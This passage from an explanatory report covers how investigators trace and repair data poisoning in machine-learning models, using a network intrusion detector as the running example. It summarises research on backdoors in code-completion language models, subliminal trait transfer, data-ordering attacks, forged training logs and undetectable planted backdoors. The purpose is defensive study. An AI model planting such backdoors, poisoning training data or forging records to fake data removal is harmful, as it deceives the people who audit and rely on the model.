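| Attack on a group of similar images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace's rankings were much more reliable than its accusations. In the group attack with four malicious suppliers, it nearly always ranked those four at the top but accused only a quarter of them. One likely reason it accused so few is that it compares each supplier with the others, so four high scores stand out less than one. This suggests that investigators could use the ranking to decide whom to examine first.

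On a malware backdoor, UTrace identified 98.4% of the malicious suppliers, compared with 5.9% for the unlearning method. Unlearning did better on some image tests, including Sleeper Agent. But it can struggle when suppliers share the same poison, since Rose and colleagues prove that removing only one of them can leave the error in place.

Keeping the data private makes the calculation slow. For 50,000 photographs on a fast local network, preparing the gradients took 374 hours under the weaker security assumptions and 1,372 hours under the stronger ones. Each traceback then took between 44 seconds and about three and a half minutes. A company that can read its own training data doesn't need the cryptography and should be able to calculate the same scores much faster.

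### Models that many parties train together

Federated learning is another way to train a shared model without pooling the data. A central server sends the current model to all the parties, each party trains it on its own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. This repeats for many rounds. A malicious party can poison its own data or manipulate the changes it returns.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe a traceback method called FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. During training, the server saves the shared model and every party's changes, by default in every tenth round. After an error, it calculates how far each party's saved changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

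s = −Σ (learning rate × (gradient of the error · the party's change)).

The sum runs over the saved rounds, and the minus sign makes s positive when a party made the wrong answer more likely.

An honest company can also have a high score, s. In a shared intrusion detector, one company might see almost nothing but harmless traffic, so its changes would push the model to call everything harmless, including the missed attack. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, which replaces the attack with a random input but keeps the answer "harmless". The honest company should score highly on both, while an attacker who trained the model to pass one kind of attack should have a high s and a low s′.

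The server groups the parties by their two scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It then flags each one whose ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

The tests covered three attacks on four image datasets and one collection of tweets, usually with 100 parties, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics classified at least 95% of the parties correctly in every case and never flagged more than three innocent ones as malicious. The saved records took up 3 to 22 gigabytes.

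However, the rule for accusing parties can flag someone even when nobody is guilty. The combined ratio is an average, so at least one group always falls at or below it, and FLForensics will flag someone whenever any group has a positive score. In one test, the trigger was so small that the attack failed almost completely, and the method missed all 20 malicious parties and accused ten innocent ones. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores differ enough for poisoning to be a plausible cause.

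Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who act only occasionally, the closest any of these experiments comes to a patient attacker. When the malicious parties attacked in every fifth round, the backdoor worked 73% of the time and FLForensics identified all of them. When each party had a 20% chance of attacking in any round, the backdoor worked only 20% of the time, but FLForensics missed 35% of the malicious parties. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for the attacker, who can evade traceback only by weakening the attack. That is less reassuring when the model is a detector, because an intruder may be able to repeat an attack that works one time in five.

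### Language models that write code

The newest of these methods applies to language models that complete programmers' code. An attacker can publish code with a hidden trigger and an insecure instruction, then wait for a company to include it in the data used to adapt its model. When a programmer writes something containing the trigger, the model suggests the insecure code.

Companies that train such models seldom save gradients, so Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, designed a method that doesn't need them. Their system, CodeTracer, which they published in July 2026, works in three stages:

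1. A separate language model reads the insecure suggestion and writes a structured description of what makes it unsafe, along with other ways to write the same thing.
2. A search program compares the insecure code with every function in the training files and selects the 500 most similar files.
3. The separate language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

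Gao and colleagues mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for one attack) with 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It also worked well when attackers padded the malicious code with irrelevant functions or added comments meant to mislead the language model. Tracing one suggestion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

In one test, most of the files CodeTracer flagged were clean, even though its false alarm rate was close to zero. It flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, but only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were false alarms. A person can still easily review 60 files.

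CodeTracer also looks for resemblance without checking whether the model would behave differently without a file, so an honest programmer's insecure code could look just like poison. Poison Forensics does check this, but in the same experiments it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues attribute this to attackers designing code to look harmless. The tiny share of poison may also have contributed, and researchers testing a rival method have less reason to tune it carefully than its inventors did.

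### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs besides an error | What it returns | Reported cost | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Final model and all training data | Suspected examples | 2 minutes to 3.5 hours per error | Six, on images and malware |
| GAS | Saved versions of the model and all training data | A score for each example | One gradient per example for each saved version | Backdoors and attacks on chosen inputs, in images, text and speech |
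| Δ-Influence | Final model and all training data | Suspected examples | A new set of influence scores for each alteration | Three, on images |
| UTrace | Saved versions of the model and compressed gradients | Ranked or accused suppliers | 374 to 1,372 hours to prepare, then minutes or less per error | Ten, on images, text and malware |
| FLForensics | Saved models and each party's changes | Suspected parties | 3 to 22 GB of storage | Three, on images and tweets |
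| CodeTracer | Training files and a separate language model | Suspected files | 47 seconds and $0.33 per error | Ten, on program code |

The company can use Poison Forensics straight away with the March backup. GAS would be a useful check on the result because it doesn't depend on unlearning. It works best with versions of the model saved partway through training. The backup may not include these, but the company can retrain on the March data and save some. If both methods flag mostly the same connections, the company can retrain without those connections and see whether the new model catches the attack, again using random removals as a comparison.

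### Starting from a known error

All of these methods start from something the model got wrong, though FIT can instead search a list of inputs for a likely target. Li and colleagues call one affected example the logical minimum for this kind of investigation. After a breach, the company has such an example if it can identify the connection the intruder used to get in. It may have none while an intruder remains undetected.

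The fixed test set can supply other errors to trace. In the earlier example, the July model missed at least 70 attacks that the January model had caught, and the company could trace each one. If many traces lead to the same connections, they deserve a closer look. As a control, staff could trace some of the attacks that both models missed. If those traces lead to the same connections, the method may just be flagging data that strongly affect the model in general.

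It is much less clear whether these high scores would hold for gradual poisoning. In all of these experiments, the attacker wanted the model to fail on inputs with a trigger, on particular inputs, or on a small group of similar ones. None of them tested traceback on poison that is spread over months of retraining and causes a slow, general loss of detection. FLForensics was tested only on targeted attacks, and the attackers in its tests who acted only occasionally did so within a single training process.

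The group attack on UTrace is the closest test of a broader loss of accuracy. The attacker chose 32 similar images and planted 1,000 mislabelled examples, 2% of the training data, to make the model misclassify those images. UTrace ranked the malicious suppliers high among the suspects but often failed to flag them. The attack still had a narrow target and took place in one training run.

A slow, general decline could be harder to trace because each error may be small. In the yellow-square test, unlearning the poison cut the probability of the wrong answer from about 91% to 0.1%. But suppose a detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.60, and months of poisoning have lowered one attack's score from 0.62 to 0.58. Unlearning almost any large group of connections might move the score by that much in either direction, so Poison Forensics could clear a poisoned group or fail to clear a clean one.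 This is a prediction based on how the method works, not a measured result, but it is a good reason not to expect 98% precision in such a case.

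## When the data are complete but the cause does not show

Suppose the company had kept every training connection, label, model and random seed since January. Its July model still catches only 89% of the old test attacks, down from 96%. The staff retrain the model without each data source in turn, trace the newly missed attacks back through the training data, and find nothing. Ordinary forgetting may fully explain the drop. But poisoning can produce the same result, because these tests depend on the harmful data making a visible difference when removed or standing out from the rest.

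### The same poison from two suppliers

An industry group might train a shared detector on data from 20 companies, two of which have had the same backdoor poison put into their data by an attacker. If either batch is enough to plant the backdoor, it will still be there when the group retrains without one of the two companies. Removing one company at a time would therefore not identify either source.

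Rose and colleagues proved an idealised version of this. In their simplest case, each supplier provides one of two datasets, one clean and one poisoned. If a single model can fit each dataset as well as any available model can, then every mixture containing some of both has the same best models, whatever the proportions.

The proof takes only a few lines. If α is the share of clean data, then

loss on the mixture = α × loss on clean data + (1 − α) × loss on poisoned data.

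Neither loss on the right can go below its own minimum, so the total can't go below the weighted sum of the two minimums. Only a model that minimizes both losses reaches that sum, because a model that does worse on one dataset can't make up for it by going below the minimum on the other. Changing α changes the sum but not which models reach it. In the industry group, leaving out one of the two poisoned companies cuts the poisoned share from 10% to 5.3%, and the best models remain the same.

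The theorem assumes that a single model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data. Backdoors usually meet this condition, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger and a large enough model can learn the trigger as a separate case. Flipped labels on ordinary traffic often don't, because a model can't classify the same connection as both "attack" and "harmless". The trained model then depends on the proportions of clean and poisoned data, and leaving out one supplier's data may have a visible effect. The theorem also assumes that training finds a best-fitting model, but real training can stop before the model has learned a rare pattern.

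### Searching for the right combination

The obvious remedy is to leave out several companies at a time. Twenty companies make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At an hour per model, the pairs take about eight days and the triples about 47. The group also doesn't know in advance how many companies to leave out together.

Leaving out a random half of the companies at a time is faster. The group could retrain 40 times, omitting a different random ten companies each time. If two companies supplied the poison, both would be absent from about 24% of the runs, or nine or ten of the 40, and the backdoor would disappear only in those runs. Any given innocent company would have less than one chance in 1,000 of being absent from all of them. With four poisoned companies, though, only about 4% of the runs would be free of poison, so the group would need many more runs.

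If the group has some data it trusts, it can reverse the test and train on the trusted data plus one company's data at a time. That takes 20 runs. The test would expose both poisoned companies, because the poison from each is enough on its own.

These shortcuts work better for a backdoor, which is either present or absent, than for a slow decline, because training on half the data, or on a small trusted set, can degrade a detector more than the poison did.

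UTrace bases its scores on gradient similarity, which avoids the problem because it does not require removing any examples. For a given saved model, an example's score is the same however many copies of it are in the training data.

In tests with 20 suppliers, UTrace did better than the method based on approximate unlearning against one attack but worse against another. When eight suppliers shared the attack on a group of similar images, UTrace flagged 60% of those suppliers and the unlearning method flagged none. When eight shared the simple BadNet backdoor, UTrace flagged only 43% of them and the unlearning method flagged all eight.

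The unlearning method can succeed despite the theorem because it trains the model to be undecided about the chosen data, which differs from leaving them out. Suppose two suppliers provide equal amounts of backdoor poison for a detector with two possible answers. After one supplier is unlearned, half of the trigger examples still train the model to answer "harmless", while the other half train it to give "harmless" a 50% chance. In the idealised calculation by Rose and colleagues, the model's confidence in the wrong answer drops from 100% to 75%. Retraining without that supplier would leave it at 100%, so approximate unlearning can reveal more about shared poison than exact removal.

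Gradient similarity can also miss poison. UTrace compares gradients at versions of the model saved at regular intervals, and Rose and colleagues note that these may miss the moment when the model learns the attack. They also suggest, though they did not build such an attack, that poison might cause the error indirectly by changing how a neural network represents its inputs, without having gradients that align with the error's.

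### Effects smaller than the noise

Poison can also escape notice because each example has so little effect. Suppose 1,000 poisoned connections contributed equally and together caused the whole seven-point fall. Each one then lowered the detection rate by 0.007 percentage points, far less than the variation of about one point between identical training runs in the earlier example.

To see an effect of d points against run-to-run variation of s points, the staff need about

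2 × ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / d)²

training runs with the data and the same number without. As before, the multipliers allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of noticing a real effect.

| Poisoned connections removed together | Effect on the detection rate | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 points | 1 |
| 300 | 2.1 points | 3 |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 26 |
| 10 | 0.07 points | about 2,500 |
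| 1 | 0.007 points | about 252,000 |

The staff can therefore counter dilution by testing large groups, but the groups have to separate poison from clean data. If the staff split the training data into ten random parts, each part contains about 100 poisoned connections. Leaving out any part improves detection by the same 0.7 points, so no part stands out. The usual control, removing the same number of examples at random, removes just as much poison. The staff have to group the data by a feature across which the poison is unevenly spread, such as account, network address, week or type of traffic. An attacker who spreads the poison evenly across all of these features leaves them little to find, though this takes many accounts and a lot of patience.

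Automatic filters can also miss poison when it makes up a small share of the data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that searches collections of captioned images for poison before training. It looks for relationships across the whole collection, such as an unusual phrase that recurs under unrelated pictures. In the main tests, it removed at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 attack set-ups, and 98.4% on average. In a separate test that varied the amount of poison from one attack, BadCLIP++, the filter missed the poison at all four nonzero rates tested below 5%.

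That result covers one attack on image data, and it matters in practice only at poisoning rates where the attack still works. But it is a useful warning, because an outsider who poisons a busy detector will often control much less than 5% of the data.

Even on collections with no poison, the filter removed between 5% and 10% of the examples when they came from a single source, and 20% when they came from several. A company that ran such a filter on its own data would therefore get a list of suspect examples whether or not anyone had attacked it.

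High recall didn't always stop the attack either. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack then succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more often than before. In a follow-up test, removing only the poison the filter had found left the attack working 79% of the time, while removing all the poison cut this to 1.6%. An investigator who removes most of the poison, retrains and sees no improvement could therefore wrongly conclude that the removed examples were harmless.

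Li, Xiao and colleagues make a good argument that dilution has limits. They reason that a small set of poison must have a strong combined influence on the model for the attack to work, and that this influence should leave some pattern in the data. One of their tests supports this. When an attacker who knew the filter varied both the pictures and the wording in BadCLIP++, the filter found only 1% of the poison, but the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 8% even without a defence. A different attack lost less of its effectiveness when it used two alternative wordings. The filter's recall fell to 13%, and the attack worked 16% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% before the change.

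The argument is weaker for gradual poisoning, because an attack that already scores close to the alarm threshold needs only a small shift.

### Examples with nothing wrong in them

Investigators often look for false labels, forged files or impossible measurements, but clean-label poison contains none of these. In the tests where UTrace flagged none of the four suppliers behind the Witches' Brew attack, it still ranked a malicious supplier first every time. An empty list of flagged suppliers may therefore simply mean that no supplier's score passed a strict threshold.

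In the Witches' Brew tests, the attacker altered the images slightly. Real traffic that nobody needed is even harder to identify as poisoning. Suppose an intruder takes over a customer's account and downloads several gigabytes of product files from the company's server at 2 a.m. every day for three months. The downloads are real, the customer is allowed to make them, and "harmless" is the correct label. The detector learns that large transfers out of the network at night are normal. The intruder then copies out the company's designs in the same way, and the detector raises no alarm.

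A traceback might well identify those downloads, and retraining without them might restore the alarm, so in that sense the investigation would succeed. But the list would show only ordinary downloads by a paying customer, and a customer with a badly designed backup would have left the same list. As with wrong labels, evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the machine that received the files.

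The company can still act on such a finding, for instance by no longer treating traffic as harmless merely because the customer had permission.

### The same data in a harmful order

Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model on one small batch of examples after another, so the order of the batches affects the result. For example, a model might be a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example in turn. If the examples are 10 and then 0, it moves to 5 and ends at 2.5. If they are 0 and then 10, it stays at 0 and ends at 5.

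Normally the order is random and these effects roughly cancel out. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who chooses the order but can't change any example or label and can't see the model. During the first pass through the data, the attacker trains a small substitute model on the same batches. In later passes, the attacker uses the substitute to estimate each example's difficulty and sorts the examples by it, for instance from easy to hard.

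On a standard set of small photographs, the model normally classified 90.5% of test images correctly. Rearranging whole batches lowered this to between 78% and 80%. Sorting individual examples into new batches kept the best accuracy to between 26% and 31%, which the models reached in the first pass, before the sorting began. On a collection of news articles, rearranging whole batches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the effect varies a lot between tasks.

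The damage can outlast the interference. In one test, the attacker sorted the data during only the tenth pass, and accuracy was still three points lower after 100 passes.

An inventory of the training data would show nothing wrong, because training used every genuine example once per pass. Removing suspicious examples wouldn't help either, because none of them caused the problem.

The researchers also planted backdoors using only genuine images. They calculated how poisoned images would have changed the model, then searched for a batch of ordinary images that would change it in nearly the same way. When they had full access to the model and used a trigger that covered the whole picture, the backdoor worked 91% of the time. Without that access, it worked 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the batch size. A second trigger, made of white lines, worked only 16% to 18% of the time without access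 to the model, compared with about 10% by chance. These backdoors depended on which images were used as well as their order, since training repeated some images and could leave others out. Counting how often training used each image could therefore expose them.

Shuffling the data undoes an attack on its order, so the staff can test for one by retraining on the same examples in ten new random orders. If the July model misses 11% of the old attacks and all ten new models miss about 4%, the problem lies in the July training run rather than in the examples. That run may just have been unlucky. To check for interference, the staff can compare the recorded order with the order that the recorded seed should produce. Shumailov and colleagues similarly recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in training came from.

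The attacker also needs control over how the training software reads its data, for example through the storage system or the data-loading code. Someone who only sends traffic to a public server doesn't have that control. A detector that learns from each connection as it arrives is a partial exception, because senders choose when their own traffic arrives.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Training data can also give a model a trait that has no visible connection with the data's content. Cloud and colleagues reported this in language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and examines when the effect occurs.

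The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without giving it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now name cats much more often than it did before training. A person who read all 10,000 training examples would find only numbers.

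The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on, weaker with a smaller or larger one, and absent when they trained the whole model. They also cite an experiment in which the effect vanished once training ignored the digits that the teacher and the student would have predicted differently. The signal was therefore in the data, but finding it required both models.

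The effect also depended on the instructions that came before each question. One student model was trained, with its standard opening instruction in place, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without the instruction, the figure was 13%, so an auditor who left it out would have found almost no sign of the preference. A company should therefore test a suspect model with the exact settings it uses in service.

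Other work suggests that the danger extends beyond such delicate conditions. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that innocuous-looking text changed the opinions that several language models expressed. The text survived eleven defences that examine or alter the data, although audits of the trained models sometimes detected it.

All of this concerns language models. It is relevant to a company that uses one to classify phishing emails or trains a model on another model's output, but it is weak evidence about a small classifier trained on connection records. The company in the running example has more likely explanations to check first.

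### Different data, nearly the same model

Even a perfect copy of a model doesn't show which data it was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly the same model. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and many batches have the same average. In a model with one parameter, two examples that push it by 2 and 4 have the same effect as two that push it by 1 and 5, because both pairs average 3.

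A dishonest model owner could exploit this. Suppose a vendor must prove that it removed suspect examples from its detector's training data. The vendor keeps the old model and edits the training log, replacing each batch that contains a suspect example with a batch of other examples that has nearly the same average gradient. An auditor who reruns any step of the altered log gets nearly the recorded result, although the vendor never retrained the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and conclude that neither the final model nor a series of saved versions can prove that training left certain data out.

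Later work disputes how well forging succeeds in practice, because forged records reproduce the training only approximately. Honest reruns also differ slightly, since computers round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences and compared them with the errors that existing forging methods leave. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance close to the honest level would catch those forgeries.

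Earlier research by Baluta and colleagues proved that existing forging methods can't match the original exactly. Suliman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to demand zero error when the auditor lacks the original hardware and software. They also examined whether better methods could produce exact forgeries. For fully connected networks, there may be infinitely many batches that give the right gradient, but most contain impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than the maximum. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but a better forging method remains possible.

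Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacements are. If a forged example's gradient has to match the original to within a small tolerance ε, the volume of suitable examples shrinks roughly in proportion to ε for linear regression and one-layer networks. For a broader class of models, they prove a bound that shrinks as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of measurements in each example and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the example hardly affects its gradient. If d − r is 20, a tolerance 100 times stricter reduces the bound by a factor of 10²⁰.

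A randomly chosen example is therefore extremely unlikely to work, but a forger doesn't choose at random. Dixit and colleagues accept that forging is possible, but argue that the forger would have to use very unusual examples, which a statistical check of the supposed training data could reveal. That seems right for a careful audit, though an auditor who checks only that each step can be approximately reproduced could still miss the forgery.

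This has only a modest effect on the company's own inquiry, because its staff have no reason to forge their own log and can compare it with hashes that an outside party received at the time. But they can't show from the July model alone that only one set of data could have produced it.

### A dishonest model builder

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest builder can deliver a model with a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions of the kind that the security of online payments also depends on. People sometimes cite this result as proof that poisoning is undetectable, which is a different claim.

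One of their methods hides a check for a digital signature inside the model. The builder, who holds a secret key, can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the builder wants. Someone without the key who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. Another method, for a particular simple type of network, hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The builder trains on clean data in the normal way and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

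Both methods require control of training. The outsider in a gradual attack controls only some of the data, so the proofs don't apply to that case. They matter to a company that buys a finished detector, because traceback can't find harmful data if the data were clean, and extensive testing won't rule out a backdoor. The company's best protection is to avoid depending on the builder, for instance by training its own model from the data with its own random numbers. That would remove a backdoor of the second kind even if no one had detected it.

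### Reporting an empty result

How strongly a finding of no evidence of poisoning suggests that nobody poisoned the detector depends on what the tests could have found. Readers can easily miss this and take the finding to mean that no poisoning occurred.

Suppose the staff left out each of three sources and each of six months in turn, retrained the July model ten times for each omission, and saw no clear improvement. Because they made nine comparisons, they set a stricter standard for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. With a variation of one point between runs, they would have had an 80% chance of noticing an improvement of about 1.5 points from any one omission. The report should give that number and the measured results with their margins of error. If leaving out the vendor's feed raised detection by 0.4 points, the 95% range runs from about −0.5 to 1.3 points, without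 adjusting for the other eight comparisons.

No such calculation exists for a traceback method applied to gradual poisoning, because the published success rates come from other kinds of attack. The staff can measure the success rate by planting poison themselves. They add a slow attack of their own design to a copy of the training data and ask colleagues who don't know the details to investigate. Each planted attack needs its own round of about 100 training runs, so five attacks would take three weeks at an hour per run. Even if the colleagues found all five, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% because there were so few trials.

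An investigation's success rate determines how far an empty result should change anyone's mind. In the earlier case, the staff put the chance of poisoning at 17%. Suppose the investigation wrongly finds poison in 5% of innocent cases. If it would detect 90% of real attacks, an empty result lowers the chance of poisoning to 2%. If it would detect 30%, the chance falls only to 13%.

A short table at the front of the report can hold the essentials. The entries here are invented.

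| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Data examined | All training data from January to July, with labels, sources and training order |
| Tests done | Nine omissions with ten runs each, ten reshuffled runs, and two traceback methods on 70 lost attacks |
| Smallest effect the omissions would probably show | 1.5 percentage points in the overall detection rate |
| Planted poison | Found three of three attacks through one source, and none of two spread across two sources |
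| Not tested | Combinations of sources, and attack methods outside the fixed test set |
| Result | No single source or month made a clear difference when left out |
| Still possible | The same poison from several sources, genuine traffic sent to mislead the detector, or ordinary forgetting |

The result in this table describes only what happened in the tests. It doesn't show that the vendor's feed is clean, because the same poison could have come from another source as well. The list of remaining possibilities should be specific to the case. It should include data forging if a vendor supplied the training log, but not if the company kept the log itself and an outside party holds the hashes.

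The company should keep the data and models even if the investigation finds no cause. If the police later seize the intruder's notes and find two account names in them, the staff can retrain the model without data from either account. Ten training runs would take about ten hours.

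## Repairing the detector and checking the repair

The company may have to repair its detector before it knows what caused the decline, or without ever finding out. Even if the staff find a bad batch of training data, deleting it may not be enough, because the batch has already changed the model, which may in turn have changed the labels on later data.

### How damage survives deletion

An update that starts from the current model keeps much of what that model has learned. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 10% of the data in a single training round. They then updated the classifiers with clean data, for up to 15 rounds in all. The backdoors faded gradually, and larger training steps made them fade sooner. The backdoors lasted longer if the attacker kept poisoning the data.

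An attacker with more access can make a backdoor last. Guo, Kumar and Tourani found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) that three ordinary backdoors stopped working after the model had learned two or three new tasks. Backdoors kept working when they were planted in the parts of the network that change least. Planting them there required tampering with the training code or controlling the training of one task, which an outsider who only sends traffic can't do.

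The staff may also overlook copies of the poison in a store of old examples, or never find some of the poison at all.

The detector's own labels can also carry the damage. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that started with 1,000 labelled images and labelled 44,000 more themselves over three rounds. Deleting some of the data changed the labels that the classifiers gave to other images, a few per round in the more accurate version and hundreds per round in the less accurate one. The deleted images were ordinary, not poison chosen to have a large effect.

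### One batch, three retrainings

Suppose strangers make 200 slow password-guessing connections to the company every week, and the vendor's feed adds another 100 correctly labeled examples. The detector has caught them all so far. Then an attacker gets 450 similar connections labeled "harmless" into the training data.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each retraining starts from scratch and uses only that week's data. Suppose also that the share of password-guessing attacks the new model misses equals the share of password-guessing examples with the wrong label. After the first retraining, the staff find the 450 connections and delete them.

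| Retraining | Examples wrongly labelled "harmless" | All examples of this attack | Missed-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the poisoned batch | 450 | 750 | 60% |
| First after deletion | 120 | 300 | 40% |
| Second after deletion | 80 | 300 | 27% |
| Third after deletion | 53 | 300 | 18% |

In the week after the deletion, the damaged detector misses 120 of the 200 new attacks. Because the missed attacks raise no alarm, the system labels them harmless and trains the next model on those labels. The missed-attack rate takes 11 retrainings to fall below 1%.

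The detector recovers only because of the vendor's 100 correct examples. Without them, the rate would stay at 60%. A detector that learned whichever label was more common would do even worse. It would miss all 200 attacks each week, and the wrong labels would always outnumber the right ones. The staff therefore have to discard or recheck every label the detector has produced since the poison first arrived.

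### Four ways to repair the model

| Repair | What it removes | What may remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Everything learned since then | Older poison | Misses more new attacks |
| Retrain from scratch on trusted data | All earlier damage | Poison in the data the company trusts | Checking labels, and less data to learn from |
| Retrain from scratch without the known poison | The poison that staff found | Undiscovered poison and the wrong labels it caused | One training run, after a search for the poison |
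| Unlearning | Part of the known poison's effect | Traces inside the model | Possible loss of accuracy |

Retraining on trusted data is the most thorough repair, but it is slow because checking 10,000 connections at two minutes each takes about 333 hours. The company also can't train on its fixed test set, because the new model would then do well on the test without necessarily being any better at catching attacks. A sensible plan is to return to an earlier version of the model first and prepare the trusted data while it runs.

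### How far back to go

Restoring an earlier version of the detector takes minutes if someone saved the model together with its threshold and preprocessing, but the detector then loses what it had learned about recent attacks. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model can lose without updates. As they rotated images of digits a little further in each of 15 rounds, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 46%. In a similar test, where they shifted the colours of small photographs, accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. The drift was artificial, so a company has to measure the drift in its own data.

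It can do this by running each saved version on the two test sets that staff used to diagnose the decline. The poison may also have created a weakness that neither test set covers. In that case, staff need a rough estimate of when the poisoning began, perhaps based on when suspicious accounts first appeared.

Suppose 100 attacks reach the network each month, half using old methods and half using new ones. For the last column, suppose also that hidden poison would let through ten more attacks a month. The April results and the chances of hidden poison are invented.

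| Version | Old attacks missed | New attacks missed | Misses a month | Chance of hidden poison | Misses a month, allowing for hidden poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 12% | 8.0 | 5% | 8.5 |
| April | 6% | 9% | 7.5 | 30% | 10.5 |
| July | 11% | 10% | 10.5 | 50% | 15.5 |

On the measured results alone, April is slightly better than January. If hidden poison would let through h more attacks a month, January is better when

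8.0 + 0.05h < 7.5 + 0.30h,

which means when h is greater than 2. A company with valuable designs to protect should probably choose January, because an attack that someone took months to prepare may do more harm than an average one.

Ignoring hidden poison, the July version beats the January version only if new methods make up more than 78% of attacks. But the January version's performance will keep getting worse. It misses 4% of the old attacks and 12% of the July attacks, a rise of about 1.3 percentage points a month. The company must also keep weekly retraining off until it has dealt with the suspect data, or the old version will learn the same poison again.

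### Retraining when some poison remains

Retraining a detector without the poisoned examples that staff have found may not repair it, because any they missed can teach the new model the same behaviour. When someone asks a company to delete their data, retraining without that data is the surest way to remove its influence, because the company knows exactly what to delete.

Even a small number of poisoned examples left in the training data can keep an attack effective after retraining. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which manipulated examples made up 1% of the training data. Even when the defender knew 80% of them, retraining without the known examples did not remove the manipulation's effect. In a collection of 50,000 images, 100 poisoned ones would remain.

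Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) used the same test in *Potion* to compare retraining with editing the model directly. They poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 images in two standard collections of 50,000 training images by adding a small white pattern to each one and giving it a false label. The defender knew of between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, or of only one in a separate test.

The Potion method estimates how much each of the model's parameters matters for the known poison and for the training data as a whole, then shrinks those that matter unusually much for the poison. If a parameter's importance is 8 for the poison and 2 for all the data, Potion multiplies it by 2/8, or a quarter. It starts with a few parameters and includes more until the model gives the attacker's label to known poisoned images only a fifth as often as before. Potion doesn't train the model further, so the model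 can't relearn the trigger from undiscovered poison.

The table shows what share of the images containing the trigger each model classified correctly, relative to a model retrained without any poison. SSD is the older editing method that Potion builds on.

| Repair | 10% to 100% of the poison known | Change in ordinary accuracy, in points | One poisoned image known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0 | 18% |
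| Retraining without the known poison | 41% | +0.04 | 19% |
| SSD | 83% | −5.7 | 18% |
| Potion | 94% | −1.4 | 68% |

Retraining's 41% average includes the cases where the defender knew all the poison, so retraining did worse than 41% in many of the other cases. Potion's impressive results come from image triggers. A gradual loss of detection may have no single pattern that an edit can remove.

These results make it important for the company to find nearly all the poison before retraining. Li and colleagues, who developed Δ-Influence, found that wrongly flagging clean examples as poison did little harm when they retrained the model, but reduced accuracy a lot when they used SSD or another unlearning method. Staff who plan to retrain can therefore remove some doubtful examples along with the clearly poisoned ones. They should still check that they aren't discarding most of their examples of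 a new attack.

Deleting training data can also activate a hidden attack. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes a backdoor in systems that control simulated robots. The backdoor stays concealed until someone deletes certain training data, then appears even after exact retraining.

### Unlearning with a complete list of poison

Most unlearning methods try to approximate retraining with a fraction of the computing. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them in the best case, with a complete list of the poisoned examples. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The tests covered a classifier of small photographs and a language model that classified film reviews, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data poisoned.

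No method removed every kind of poison. The next table shows the classifier's accuracy after an attack that poisoned 2.5% of its data to degrade its overall performance.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
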